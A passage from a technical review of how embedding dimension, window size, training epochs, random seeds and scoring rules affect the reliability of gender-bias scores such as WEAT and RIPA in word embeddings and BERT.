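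### Evidence for a trend with dimension

Some of the 32 correlations, eight for each of four kinds of embedding, are positive and others are negative. Rai and Awekar tested CBOW, fastText, five versions of BERT and three of ELMo, an older language model. The threshold for a significant correlation depends on the number of dimensions used to calculate it.

| Embeddings | Dimensions tested | Correlation needed for 5% significance | Correlations that reach it | Negative and positive correlations |
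|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 7 | 0.75 | 2 | 6 and 2 |
| fastText | 7 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
| BERT | 5 | 0.88 | 2 | 6 and 2 |
| ELMo | 3 | 0.997 | 0 | 4 and 4 |

Five of the 32 correlations are significant, where chance alone would produce one or two. None of the five would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The excess over chance is also weaker evidence than it would be if the tests were independent, because the eight tests on each algorithm use the same few models. One unusual CBOW model could therefore affect several tests at once.

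The 1,000-dimensional model has the most influence on the correlation because it is so far from the others that it accounts for two thirds of the total variation in dimension. If the other six models all had the same score and only this one differed, the correlation would be 0.88 in absolute value. If only the 20-dimensional model differed, it would be 0.37. CBOW's two significant correlations, −0.85 and −0.84, are close to what a different score at 1,000 dimensions alone would produce. A real change confined to the range from 20 to 100 dimensions would barely show in the correlation. Correlating the scores with the logarithm of the dimension would have spread the influence more evenly across the models.

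Rai and Awekar also did not repeat any training run. WEAT scores vary between random seeds, so with only one model per dimension, the effect of the seed cannot be separated from the effect of dimension. Seed variation might account for all of CBOW's deviation of 0.11 on the disease test, but it is less likely to explain the 0.55 on flowers and insects. Training with several seeds at each dimension would settle this by showing whether scores differ more between dimensions than between seeds at the same dimension.

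Rai and Awekar conclude that there is no particular correlation between bias and dimension. Their data support only the weaker claim that they found no trend common to all the tests. Seven data points are too few to rule out a moderate trend in any single test, since a true correlation of 0.5 would reach significance in only about one such experiment in five. Their other conclusion, that scores vary considerably with dimension, accurately describes the models they trained, but it is still unclear how much of that variation was caused by dimension.

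### Whether CBOW scores higher than fastText at every dimension

The published means and standard deviations are enough to check whether the order of the two algorithms could reverse. Schröder and colleagues also prove a limit on standardised values, so none of seven values can lie more than √6 (about 2.45) standard deviations from their mean. On the names test, CBOW therefore never scored below 1.75 and fastText never scored above 0.25, so CBOW at any tested dimension scored higher than fastText at any other. The same holds for mental and physical disease (at least 1.28 against at most 0.44) and for instruments and weapons (at least 0.96 against at most 0.79).

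For mathematics against the arts and science against the arts, the limits overlap by only 0.05 and 0.10. The order could reverse only if one extreme model in each algorithm accounted for nearly all of that algorithm's variation, so CBOW almost certainly scored higher there too. The order is less certain for flowers and insects and for European-American and African-American names, where CBOW has the higher mean but its scores vary widely. For young and old people's names, there is no clear order because fastText's mean is higher by 0.33, which is less than CBOW's deviation.

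Dimension alone doesn't explain why CBOW scored higher on most of the tests. FastText's results look odd. On six of the eight tests its mean is within one chance standard deviation of zero, and its −0.49 on the names test links male names with family, the reverse of the usual stereotype. All seven of Ono and colleagues' models gave positive scores on that test before whitening. FastText may capture these associations weakly because it builds vectors partly from spelling, or these particular vectors may be poor. Rai and Awekar did not vary the window or the number of epochs, so the algorithms' order could still depend on either.

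### BERT and ELMo

In BERT and ELMo, a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in. Rai and Awekar therefore used a variant of WEAT that places the words in simple templates such as "X is Y". They used published models instead of training their own. The BERT models ranged from BERT-tiny, with 128 dimensions, to BERT-large, with 1,024, and the ELMo models ranged from a compressed version with 256 dimensions to the original with 1,024.

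On the names test, the BERT versions had a mean score of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 1.25. A standard deviation that large requires the highest and lowest scores to differ by at least 2.2. No score can exceed 2, so at least one version must have scored below zero, which means it linked male names with family. Choosing a different size of BERT can therefore reverse the sign of the result. But we cannot attribute the reversal to dimension, because the smaller versions also have fewer layers and far fewer parameters.

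Such models can score very differently even at the same dimension. In Ono and colleagues' results, BERT-base, RoBERTa and GPT-2 scored 0.99, 1.44 and 0.30 on the names test, although all three have 768-dimensional vectors and 12 layers. GPT-2's vectors point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.997 between random pairs. Its score on instruments and weapons was −0.87 before whitening, which would make weapons the more pleasant of the two, and 1.05 afterwards.

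### Current text-embedding models

Search and recommendation systems now mostly use text-embedding models, which turn a sentence or a whole document into one vector. WEAT is still used to audit language models. For example, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports gender effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 in an audit of models for recruitment. Recent comparisons are usually between models from different companies, so dimension changes along with the training data and other factors.

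Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo come closest to separating them in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, because three of their five models have the same dimension. They scored each of 100,000 common words with a single-word version of WEAT and counted how many leaned male.

| Model | Dimensions, as listed | Share of words leaning male |
|---|---|---|
| Google text-embedding-004 | 300 | 71% |
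| BGE-M3 | 1,024 | 54% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 1,024 | 67% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 1,024 | 86% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 37% |

The three 1,024-dimensional models differ by up to 32 percentage points, and the 300-dimensional model falls between them. OpenAI's model has the most dimensions and the fewest male-leaning words, but it is the only model of that size, so these results can't show whether the two are related. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), which compared embedding models on finding candidates and jobs, similarly found that architecture and training data appeared to matter more for fairness than the number of parameters.

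Some comparisons use raw cosines without standardising them, so differences in scale between models can affect the results. In *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024) subtracted each occupation's cosine with male words from its cosine with female words. The largest female-leaning difference was about 0.035 in AI21's model and about 0.150 in Amazon's, and they inferred that Amazon's was more sharply biased at the extremes. But if cosines of every kind vary about four times as much in Amazon's model, the two models are about equally biased relative to their own scales. The researchers did not correct for this possibility.

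In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) compared men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, treating a lower average cosine as a sign of more gender bias. The multilingual model E5-Base scored 0.776, and a version trained further on targets generated by the original model scored 0.599. Yadav then checked this result by subtracting the average vector or removing the directions of greatest variation, and the difference between the two models became unstable and sometimes changed sign. The extra training did not change the architecture, so raw cosines can be misleading even when the dimension stays the same.

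The direction of an association seems to be more stable than its size. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) correlated how male a word or phrase is with how concrete people rate it, in 12 models ranging from older word embeddings to recent language models. Uniform shrinkage does not affect a correlation, just as it does not affect a WEAT effect size. The correlation was negative in all 12 models, meaning that abstract terms leaned male, but it ranged from −0.066 to −0.233. For single words alone, one model had a small positive correlation.

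Some newer models would allow a much cleaner test of dimension, because their vectors still work after shortening. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022) introduced the training method behind them and left the relation between vector size and encoded bias to future work. To shorten a vector, a user keeps its first m numbers, discards the rest and rescales the result to length 1. This requires no retraining, so the corpus, the seed and every other setting stay fixed. A researcher could run WEAT on the same vectors at 768, 512, 256 and 128 dimensions and attribute any change in the score to the discarded numbers. The result might not hold for models trained at a smaller size.

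Users may shorten vectors to save storage. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), a study of code search, reduced a model's vectors from 768 to 256 dimensions, which cut the search index to a third of its size and kept 99.9% of the retrieval quality. At 32 dimensions, the model still kept 84%. But good retrieval does not guarantee that a bias score has stayed the same. When Ono and colleagues whitened the word2vec vectors, agreement with human similarity ratings changed by less than 0.03, while the bias score for mathematics and the arts almost disappeared.

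## Window size, training epochs and agreement between repeated runs

Rai and Awekar trained each model only once, so they could not separate the effect of dimension from that of the random seed. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, trained five models with different seeds at every setting, varying the dimension, number of epochs and window size for CBOW, GloVe and fastText. They compared the five mainly by stability, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that two sets of vectors have in common. Stability shows how much of an embedding depends on chance, but it doesn't measure bias.

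### Counting shared neighbours

To calculate the stability of a word w, one lists the k words whose vectors have the highest cosines with the vector of w. If N₁(w) is this list in one set of vectors and N₂(w) is the list in another, then

stability(w) = |N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w)| / k

where the numerator is the number of words on both lists. The stability of an algorithm is the average over its whole vocabulary.

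In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) trained skip-gram three times on arts articles from the New York Times and listed the ten nearest neighbours of *international* each time. The first and second lists shared four words (*metropolitan*, *national*, *rhode* and *society*), the first and third shared three, and the second and third shared five. The average overlap is four words out of ten, so the stability of *international* is 40%. Two random lists from that vocabulary would share almost no words, so the runs agree far more than chance would predict. Still, only *metropolitan* and *national* appear on all three lists, so many of the neighbours a researcher interpreted from a single run would be accidental.

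The measure does not reflect how far a neighbour drops in the list. A fall from tenth place to eleventh counts as a loss, just like a fall to ten-thousandth. Borah and colleagues found that the length of the list made little difference beyond ten words. For CBOW and GloVe, stability rose up to about that length and then levelled off, while for fastText it fell slightly as the list grew.

The four corpora contained 41 to 49 million words each and came from Wikipedia, news articles, song lyrics and the proceedings of the European Parliament. An algorithm's average stability gives every word equal weight, including rare ones. The Wikipedia sample had a vocabulary of 216,580 words, most of which must have been uncommon, whereas lists for measuring bias consist mainly of common words. Frequent words tended to be more stable, but stability varied widely among words of similar frequency. The average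 is therefore a poor guide to the stability of a particular word such as *nurse*.

### The effect of each setting

Borah and colleagues changed one setting at a time and saw similar trends in all four corpora.

| Change | fastText | GloVe | CBOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dimensions | Rises, levels off near 300 | Starts low, rises steeply, levels off near 300 | Rises, levels off near 300 |
| More epochs | Stays near 90% | Rises up to 5 epochs, then falls | Rises |
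| Wider window, up to 10 words | Falls slightly | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Window beyond 10 words | Little change | Little change | Little change |

At 300 dimensions, two fastText runs shared about 80% of their neighbours. Borah and colleagues also compared 100-dimensional vectors with vectors of other sizes. Agreement dropped quickly as the size fell towards 50 and more slowly as it rose towards 800, so the dimension affects which words are neighbours as well as how consistent the neighbours are between runs.

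More epochs probably help CBOW because its vectors start at random values. A rare word receives six times as many adjustments in 30 epochs as in five, so its starting value matters less. GloVe's decline after five epochs is harder to explain, and Borah and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps the early passes fit the large co-occurrence counts, which lead every run towards similar vectors, while later passes fit small, noisy counts, which different runs can fit differently.

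Stopping GloVe after five passes would still be risky. Pennington and colleagues used 50 to 100, and Borah and colleagues did not test the quality of the vectors after five. Spirling and Rodriguez (2019), in *Word Embeddings*, a working paper on political text, stopped training GloVe when its error had almost stopped falling. This kind of rule ties the number of passes to how well the vectors fit the corpus.

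For fastText, adding an epoch changed words' neighbours more than changing the seed did. Two runs with different seeds and the same number of epochs shared about 90% of neighbours, but runs of four and five epochs shared only about 60%. Borah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fastText vectors change little between successive epochs and that training can stop early, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% change in neighbours. Some of that change may come from the learning-rate schedule, which depends on the total number of epochs.

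Borah and colleagues attribute the small effect of widening the window beyond ten words to sentence length, because the window stops at the end of a sentence. They had also removed very common words such as *the*, which shortened the sentences further. Lison and Kutuzov's *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) reports an average sentence length of 21.7 words in a large news corpus and 7.3 in film subtitles. A window of ten covers the whole of a seven-word sentence, so the same window size can give two corpora different amounts of context.

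Window size may have opposite effects on CBOW and GloVe because the two algorithms use context words differently. CBOW averages all the context words before making its prediction, so a wider window blurs the average. In GloVe, a wider window adds to the counts and leaves fewer word pairs without any. The way the two algorithms weight distance probably matters little, since with a window of ten, words six to ten places away contribute 27% of the total context weight in word2vec and 22% in GloVe. Skip-gram predicts each neighbour separately, so a wider window gives it more training examples. CBOW's loss of stability may therefore not apply to SGNS, the variant that Du and colleagues used to study bias.

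Spirling and Rodriguez show that the effect of window size also depends on the dimension. They trained GloVe on 340 million words of speeches in the US Congress, combining five windows from 1 to 48 words with five dimensions from 50 to 450. They ran each combination with ten seeds, producing 250 sets of vectors. To compare runs, they ranked the entire vocabulary by similarity to a given word and correlated the rankings, which avoids the arbitrary cutoff of counting shared neighbours among the top ten.

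Wider windows gave more consistent rankings at low dimensions, in line with the slight rise that Borah and colleagues found. This advantage shrank as the dimension increased, and for randomly chosen words it eventually reversed. In a much smaller corpus, two million words of presidential State of the Union speeches, it reversed above 100 dimensions. For ten political words such as *democracy* and *taxes*, it did not reverse in the congressional speeches at any dimension tested. A test of window sizes at a single dimension could therefore show wider windows making GloVe's rankings either more or less consistent.

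### Whether the order of the algorithms holds

Borah and colleagues rank fastText as the most stable algorithm, followed by GloVe and then word2vec. FastText ranked first throughout their sweeps and was the most stable of the three for 63% of individual words, compared with 24% for GloVe and 13% for CBOW.

The differences in stability between the algorithms depend on the settings. From 300 dimensions upwards, GloVe was about as stable as fastText. As the number of epochs increased, CBOW approached GloVe, but both remained below 60% even after 30 epochs, while fastText stayed near 90%.

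Borah and colleagues did not combine the settings that suited GloVe best. GloVe came close to fastText's 80% in the dimension sweep but stayed below 60% at 30 epochs, so its score must depend on more than the setting being varied. GloVe with 300 or more dimensions and about five epochs might match or beat fastText. The evidence supports ranking fastText first within each sweep, but not for every combination of settings.

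FastText's stability may also come partly from spelling, since words such as *waitress* and *actress* share part of their vectors whatever the seed. Similarly spelled neighbours will then recur from run to run, even if the corpus gives little evidence that their meanings are related. An algorithm that ignored the corpus and matched words by spelling alone would have a stability of 100%. Stability alone is therefore not a good reason to choose fastText for bias research, particularly as Rai and Awekar's fastText models showed only weak associations on most WEAT tests.

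Wendlandt and colleagues also found GloVe more stable than word2vec, using different corpora and word2vec's skip-gram variant. They tested PPMI instead of fastText as the third algorithm. PPMI builds a table of positive pointwise mutual information and compresses it into short vectors. GloVe was the most stable, PPMI was nearly as stable, and word2vec was much less stable. They kept the window at five words and ran GloVe for 50 or 100 iterations, far beyond the point where Borah and colleagues saw its stability begin to fall. GloVe's lead over word2vec therefore does not depend on stopping GloVe's training early, though more epochs might have narrowed the gap by making word2vec more stable.

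However, the two studies measure slightly different things. Wendlandt and colleagues used seven corpora, three algorithms and five dimensions, for a total of 105 configurations. Their 27,794,025 data points equal 2,521 words times 105 squared, so they evidently compared every configuration with itself and every other. Only about 1% of these comparisons are between runs that differ in the seed alone. The rest also reflect changes of corpus, algorithm or dimension.

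Even their comparison of algorithms within a single corpus appears to mix dimensions. PPMI has no random component, so repeated runs with the same settings would be 100% stable, well above GloVe's score. PPMI's score can only have been similar to GloVe's if the average included vectors of different dimensions. GloVe's good result therefore partly reflects how little its neighbours changed with dimension, as well as how little they changed between seeds.

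Wendlandt and colleagues then used a regression to predict stability from properties of the word, the corpus and the algorithm, which explained 30% of the variation. The position at which a word first appears in the training text had the largest weights, but removing it lowered the variation explained by only one percentage point. The order of the training text can affect only word2vec, because GloVe trains on a table of counts. Wendlandt and colleagues recommend either using GloVe or choosing a good order for word2vec's training text.

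Vectors with low stability can still be useful. Borah and colleagues averaged each word's vectors from several runs and used the result to label words by part of speech. Accuracy improved when they averaged more than seven runs, which suggests that different runs captured complementary information. Spirling and Rodriguez advise against averaging the vectors, because each run has its own coordinate system. They recommend calculating the measure of interest for each run and averaging the results. This method is safer for bias scores, and it also shows how much the scores vary between runs.

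### What window size does to meaning

Window size affects the kind of similarity an embedding captures. A word's immediate neighbours largely determine which other words could take its place in a sentence, so narrow windows tend to group words with similar functions. Wide windows take in more of the surrounding subject matter, so they tend to group words on similar topics.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, illustrate the difference with skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. With a window of five, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter novels, included the characters *Dumbledore*, *Malfoy* and *Snape*. With a window of two, they included *Sunnydale*, *Blandings* and *Collinwood*, fictional places from other stories. The neighbours of *Florida* were mostly Florida cities at a window of five, but *Alabama* and *Texas* joined the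 list at a window of two. Of the top five neighbours, the two windows share three for *Batman*, two for *Florida* and none for *Hogwarts*. Some of that disagreement may be due to chance, because the paper lists only one set of neighbours per window.

Larger tests support the pattern. Melamud, McClosky and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings*, trained skip-gram on about 10 billion words with windows of 1, 5 and 10. The widest window agreed best with people's ratings of topical relatedness. Lison and Kutuzov found that narrow windows did best on a test of functional similarity. In their analogy tests, a window of 10 was best for subtitles and a window of 2 for news.

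Word2vec draws its window sizes at random, which may hide part of the effect of window size, since half the draws are five or less when the nominal window is ten. Ri and Tsuruoka (2020), in *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings*, used fixed windows and matched words with their translations. Matching accuracy rose with window size, most consistently for nouns and adjectives, which make up most of the target lists in bias tests.

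A bias score could move in either direction when the window widens. Take the invented sentence "The nurse said she would call the doctor before he left." GloVe would add the following weights to its co-occurrence table:

| Window | *nurse* with *she* | *nurse* with *he* | *doctor* with *she* | *doctor* with *he* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

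With a window of two, each occupation occurs only with its own pronoun. With a window of ten, each occurs with both, so the sentence is weaker evidence of a gender difference. The contrast would fade more in word2vec, because *doctor* would have a weight of 0.7 with *she* and 0.9 with *he*. But a wide window could also strengthen an association. If articles about nurses and articles about women often mention childbirth, *nurse* and *she* will share more topical context, and their vectors may move closer together. Which effect is stronger depends on the corpus and the word lists.

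*Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender* (2020) describes a classifier that predicted the gender of Swedish nouns from their vectors. Its accuracy was 91.7% when the vectors came from a window of one word and 74.5% with a window of five. For neuter nouns, precision fell from 81.7% to 20.6%. Swedish articles and adjectives change with the gender of the noun and usually stand next to it, so a narrow window captures them. Words that reflect social stereotypes have no such fixed position, so the result may not apply to social bias.

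### Direct evidence on bias scores

Direct evidence of how window size changes an embedding's bias score is thin. Most studies that retrain vectors with different windows report accuracy or neighbours. The closest measurement comes from Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, who scored text by counting words without training an embedding. Apart from a constant that is the same for every word, their score for a word w is

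bias(w) = log [P(w | female words) / P(w | male words)]

where each probability is the share of the words near female or male terms that are w. The formula has a close connection to SGNS, whose target for each pair of words is PMI minus log k. Subtracting the target for *he* from the target for *she* cancels log k and leaves the logarithm of the same kind of ratio. A change in the counts therefore changes what SGNS is trained to reproduce, although bias scores use cosines between word vectors instead of these dot products.

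Bordia and Bowman compared a fixed window of ten words on each side with an unlimited window in which a word's weight shrinks by 5% with each step away. They averaged the absolute scores for three corpora.

| Corpus | Ten-word window | Unlimited window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 | 3.81 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 3.70 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The order of the corpora stayed the same, but the scores for two of them more than quadrupled. One would expect the scores to fall, because, as Bordia and Bowman note, a word would occur equally often with both genders if the context were truly infinite. The treatment of rare or missing pairs may have inflated the scores. Bordia and Bowman also tried several fixed windows between 5 and 15 words but report results only for the ten-word window, so their figures do not show how bias changes as a fixed window widens.

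Spirling and Rodriguez provide indirect evidence that larger windows make little difference. For their ten political words, GloVe vectors with windows of 6 and 48 gave similarity rankings that correlated at 0.92, and human judges did not clearly prefer either model's neighbours. They recommend a window of 6 with 300 dimensions. The 2022 journal version of *Word Embeddings* likewise describes the results as "generally robust to such choices".

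A gender score could be less robust than these rankings, because it depends on the difference between two similar cosines. Suppose that cosines with *she* correlate at a between two windows, as do cosines with *he*, and that the two sets of cosines correlate with each other at r. If they are equally spread out and the window changes them independently, the *she* minus *he* differences correlate between windows at

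(a − r) / (1 − r)

A high correlation between whole similarity rankings does not guarantee a stable gender score, if that score is the difference between a word's similarity to *she* and its similarity to *he*. Suppose the similarities to each pronoun correlate at 0.92 between two window sizes, and the similarities to *she* and *he* correlate at 0.80 with each other. If changing the window affects the two pronouns independently, the differences correlate at only (0.92 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.60 between window sizes. A new window probably shifts *she* and *he* in similar ways, which would make the differences more consistent than that.

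There is slightly more direct evidence on epochs. For *Is Wikipedia succeeding in reducing gender bias?*, a bachelor's seminar paper from Delft University of Technology, Schmahl, Tax and colleagues trained word2vec on copies of Wikipedia from different years. They used a single epoch because "more iterations did not impact the bias values". They measured bias with WEAT's association s, averaged over a set of words such as career words. The result may not hold for a small corpus. A complete copy of Wikipedia is far larger than the samples that Borah and colleagues used, so one epoch adjusts a typical word's vector many more times. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* reports that SGNS cosines can also change from epoch to epoch when the text has been shuffled so that its word order carries no meaning.

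Retraining with a different seed can change the results of some bias tests much more than others. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes twenty 500-dimensional word2vec models that differed only in their seeds. WEAT showed strong gender associations in all of them, but for race the seed often determined whether an association was statistically significant. Because all these tests used the same twenty models, a single stability figure for the embeddings could not have predicted which results would hold.

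## Reliability of gender bias scores under changed settings

Du and colleagues studied how consistent gender bias scores are when the training seed, the scoring formula or the choice of words changes. They trained SGNS and GloVe on posts from two Reddit forums, r/AskScience and r/AskHistorians, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 32 seeds for each combination of algorithm and corpus, which produced 192 sets of 300-dimensional vectors. They scored words against 23 gender pairs, such as *he*/*she* and *nephews*/*nieces*.

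Their methods come from psychological testing, where a test is reliable if it gives consistent results when something irrelevant changes. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so reliability alone doesn't show that a score captures gender bias.

| Kind of reliability | What changes | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Random seed | Intraclass correlation |
| Agreement between scoring rules | Formula for the bias score | Intraclass correlation |
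| Internal consistency | Words in a list, or gender pairs | Cronbach's alpha |

### The three scoring rules

Each rule scores a word w against a masculine word m and a feminine word f. Positive scores lean masculine.

cosine difference = cos(w, m) − cos(w, f)

RIPA = w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖

neighbourhood score = (masculine neighbours − feminine neighbours) / 100

The cosine difference equals WEAT's association s when each attribute set contains one word. RIPA, the relational inner product association, measures how far the word's vector extends along the direction from f to m. The neighbourhood score is the share of the word's 100 nearest neighbours with a positive cosine difference minus the share with a negative one. A word with 60 masculine and 40 feminine neighbours scores 0.20.

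If m and f have the same length L, the first two rules are closely related:

RIPA = cosine difference × ‖w‖ × L / ‖m − f‖

They then always agree on whether a word leans masculine or feminine. But RIPA gives larger scores to words with long vectors and to gender pairs whose two vectors are close together.

### Agreement between seeds

For each word and scoring rule, Du and colleagues arranged the scores in a table with a row for each gender pair and a column for each seed. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is high when the rows differ in the same way in every column. The following invented example has three gender pairs and two seeds.

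| Gender pair | *nurse*, seed 1 | *nurse*, seed 2 | *clerk*, seed 1 | *clerk*, seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *he*, *she* | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| *man*, *woman* | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| *father*, *mother* | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Average | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

With n rows and k columns, the formula is

ICC = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E))

where R reflects how much the row averages differ, C how much the column averages differ, and E the variation left after removing both. All three are mean squares, the quantities used in an analysis of variance. For *nurse*, R is 0.0032, C is 0.0006 and E is 0.0002, which gives an ICC of 0.82. By the guideline that Du and colleagues follow, values below 0.5 are poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent.

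For *clerk*, C and E are the same as for *nurse*, but the three gender pairs give similar scores, so R is only 0.0002 and the ICC is zero. Yet the average score moves from −0.07 to −0.05 for both words. The ICC therefore measures how consistent the differences between gender pairs are across seeds, relative to the size of those differences. Most researchers report only the average over the pairs, and the standard deviation of that average across seeds would be a more direct measure of its reliability.

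Most words had an ICC above 0.6 under every scoring rule. For SGNS on WikiText-103, about one word (0.01%) in a list of 10,000 frequent words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary, which includes many rare words. Du and colleagues also calculated an ICC for each gender pair, with words as the rows. Singular pairs such as *boy* and *girl* tended to be more reliable than plural ones such as *boys* and *girls*.

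These results apply only to gender. Race associations were much less consistent across the 20 word2vec models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Checking accuracy would not have revealed this, because all 20 models scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on analogies.

### Agreement between scoring rules

To compare the rules, Du and colleagues averaged each score over the 32 seeds and put the three rules in the columns. They used a version of the ICC that ignores constant differences between columns:

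ICC = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E)

For *nurse* in the example, this version gives 0.88 instead of 0.82 because it ignores seed 2's higher average score. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions because a gap between them indicates a systematic difference between columns.

Agreement was low for most words and most gender pairs in all three corpora, but the correlations between the rules were high: 0.92 between the cosine difference and RIPA, 0.90 between the cosine difference and the neighbourhood score, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbourhood score.

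A difference in scale could explain how both can be true. If one rule's scores were exactly five times another's, the two would correlate perfectly, but their ICC would be only 0.38. Du and colleagues define agreement in terms of "normalised magnitude", although their equations include no rescaling step. Scale is probably not the whole explanation, because RIPA scores grow with the length of a word's vector, yet vector length explained almost none of the variation between words in how well the rules agreed.

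Another difference is that the correlations seem to compare words, while the ICC for a word compares gender pairs. The rules could agree that *nurse* leans more feminine than *carpenter* but disagree about whether *nurse* leans more feminine when scored with *he* and *she* or with *uncle* and *aunt*. The choice of rule should therefore matter less to someone who only wants to rank occupations than the low ICCs suggest.

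Du and colleagues call this kind of agreement inter-rater consistency, treating the rules like human raters who judge the same thing. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) object that the rules are separate measuring instruments, so comparing them tests whether they measure the same property, which is a question of validity. If this objection is right, averaging the three rules would not bring a researcher closer to a single true score the way averaging over seeds can.

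### Consistency within a word list

A WEAT target set such as mathematics or the arts contains several words, and its score is meaningful only if they behave somewhat alike. Cronbach's alpha measures this for a list of n words:

α = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total)

The variances here measure how much scores change from one gender pair to the next. If the words' scores rise and fall together, the total score varies much more than the individual scores do, and alpha approaches 1.

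Du and colleagues calculated alpha for six lists of eight words and found that most lists reached 0.7, the usual minimum. In WikiText-103, the family list was much more consistent than the mathematics list. The mathematics list was consistent in r/AskScience, but in r/AskHistorians its alpha was low and varied widely with the algorithm and scoring rule. Historians may use words such as *numbers* and *addition* mostly in everyday senses but *calculus* in its technical sense.

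A minimum alpha of 0.7 is not very demanding. If all the words' scores vary equally, eight words reach it with an average correlation of 0.23. Du and colleagues also applied alpha to the 23 gender pairs, which need an average correlation of only 0.09. A high alpha can also indicate redundancy. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that a test made up of copies of one item would be perfectly consistent.

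### What the algorithm's share includes

Du and colleagues then used a regression to find out why some words have more reliable scores than others, dividing the variance in reliability among properties of the word, the corpus and the algorithm.

| Source of variance | Reliability across seeds | Agreement between scoring rules |
|---|---|---|
| Word properties, plus the scoring rule in the first column | 32.6% | 5.8% |
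| Corpus | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| Algorithm | 18.0% | 43.1% |
| Unexplained | 48.2% | 48.4% |

The corpus made little difference in either case. For reliability across seeds, the most important word property was how little the word's vector moved between runs, measured after rotating the two sets of vectors to align them. Unlike the share of common neighbours, this measure also captures small movements. It may depend on the algorithm, so the 32.6% could include part of the algorithm's influence.

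The algorithm's shares also include the effects of the default window size and number of iterations, which were both 5 for SGNS and both 15 for GloVe. Because these settings never varied independently of the algorithm, neither the regression nor any other analysis of the same scores could separate their effects from the algorithm's.

The window size and the number of iterations could both matter. If bias scores behave as GloVe's nearest neighbours did in the sweeps by Borah, Barman and Awekar, GloVe's default window made its scores more reliable and its default number of iterations made them less reliable. The algorithm's share could be larger or smaller under other settings.

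Even without this confound, the 18% share of variance would not show whether GloVe or SGNS was more reliable, because shares of variance measure the size of an effect but not its direction. With only two algorithms, the estimate also rests on a single difference, so it is weak evidence of how much algorithms differ in general.

Besides warning that an untuned comparison cannot settle which algorithm is more reliable, Du and colleagues could have reduced the confound by also training SGNS with GloVe's window and number of iterations, and vice versa. For one corpus with 32 seeds, this would mean training 64 more sets of vectors, a third of the number they had already trained. The comparison still wouldn't be entirely equal, because the same settings work differently in each algorithm, but it would show whether the difference between the algorithms remains when their settings are swapped.

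### Retraining SGNS with other settings

In an appendix, Du and colleagues retrained SGNS on r/AskHistorians to see whether their results depended on the settings. They reduced the number of iterations from 5 to 3 and, in a separate test, the dimension from 300 to 100. The reliability values changed, but the overall trends stayed the same for all three kinds of reliability.

With shorter vectors or less training, SGNS scores still mostly agree across seeds and mostly disagree across scoring rules. This is evidence that the main findings are not specific to 300 dimensions or 5 iterations. But the range tested was narrow, with no change of window and no more than 5 iterations, and the researchers did not vary dimensions and iterations together.

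The check did not include GloVe, so it cannot show whether SGNS and GloVe would keep their order. The order could change even though the trends persisted. Suppose the median ICC across words is 0.80 for SGNS and 0.84 for GloVe (invented figures), and a new setting raises the SGNS median to 0.87. Most words would still have an ICC above 0.6, so the general finding would stand, but SGNS would now be the more reliable algorithm. Du and colleagues plot the results but do not estimate how much the values changed, so readers cannot easily compare the change with the original difference between the algorithms. They also did not repeat the regression, so it is unknown whether the 18% and 43% would change.

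### Seeds and bias scores in BERT

Bias scores for BERT seem to depend more on the seed. BERT first learns to predict hidden words in a large corpus, which is called pretraining. Developers then usually fine-tune it by training it further on a particular task. Pretraining takes a lot of computation, so most studies of bias use one published model. Each of the 25 pretraining runs in *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips.

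Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, pretrained five copies each of BERT-base and BERT-large that differed only in the seed, then tested them with a sentence-template version of WEAT. On many of the tests, some copies had positive effect sizes and others negative ones, and statistical significance was erratic. After fine-tuning, however, the copies performed almost equally well on ordinary tasks. For example, the BERT-base copies averaged 91.2% accuracy at classifying sentiment, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

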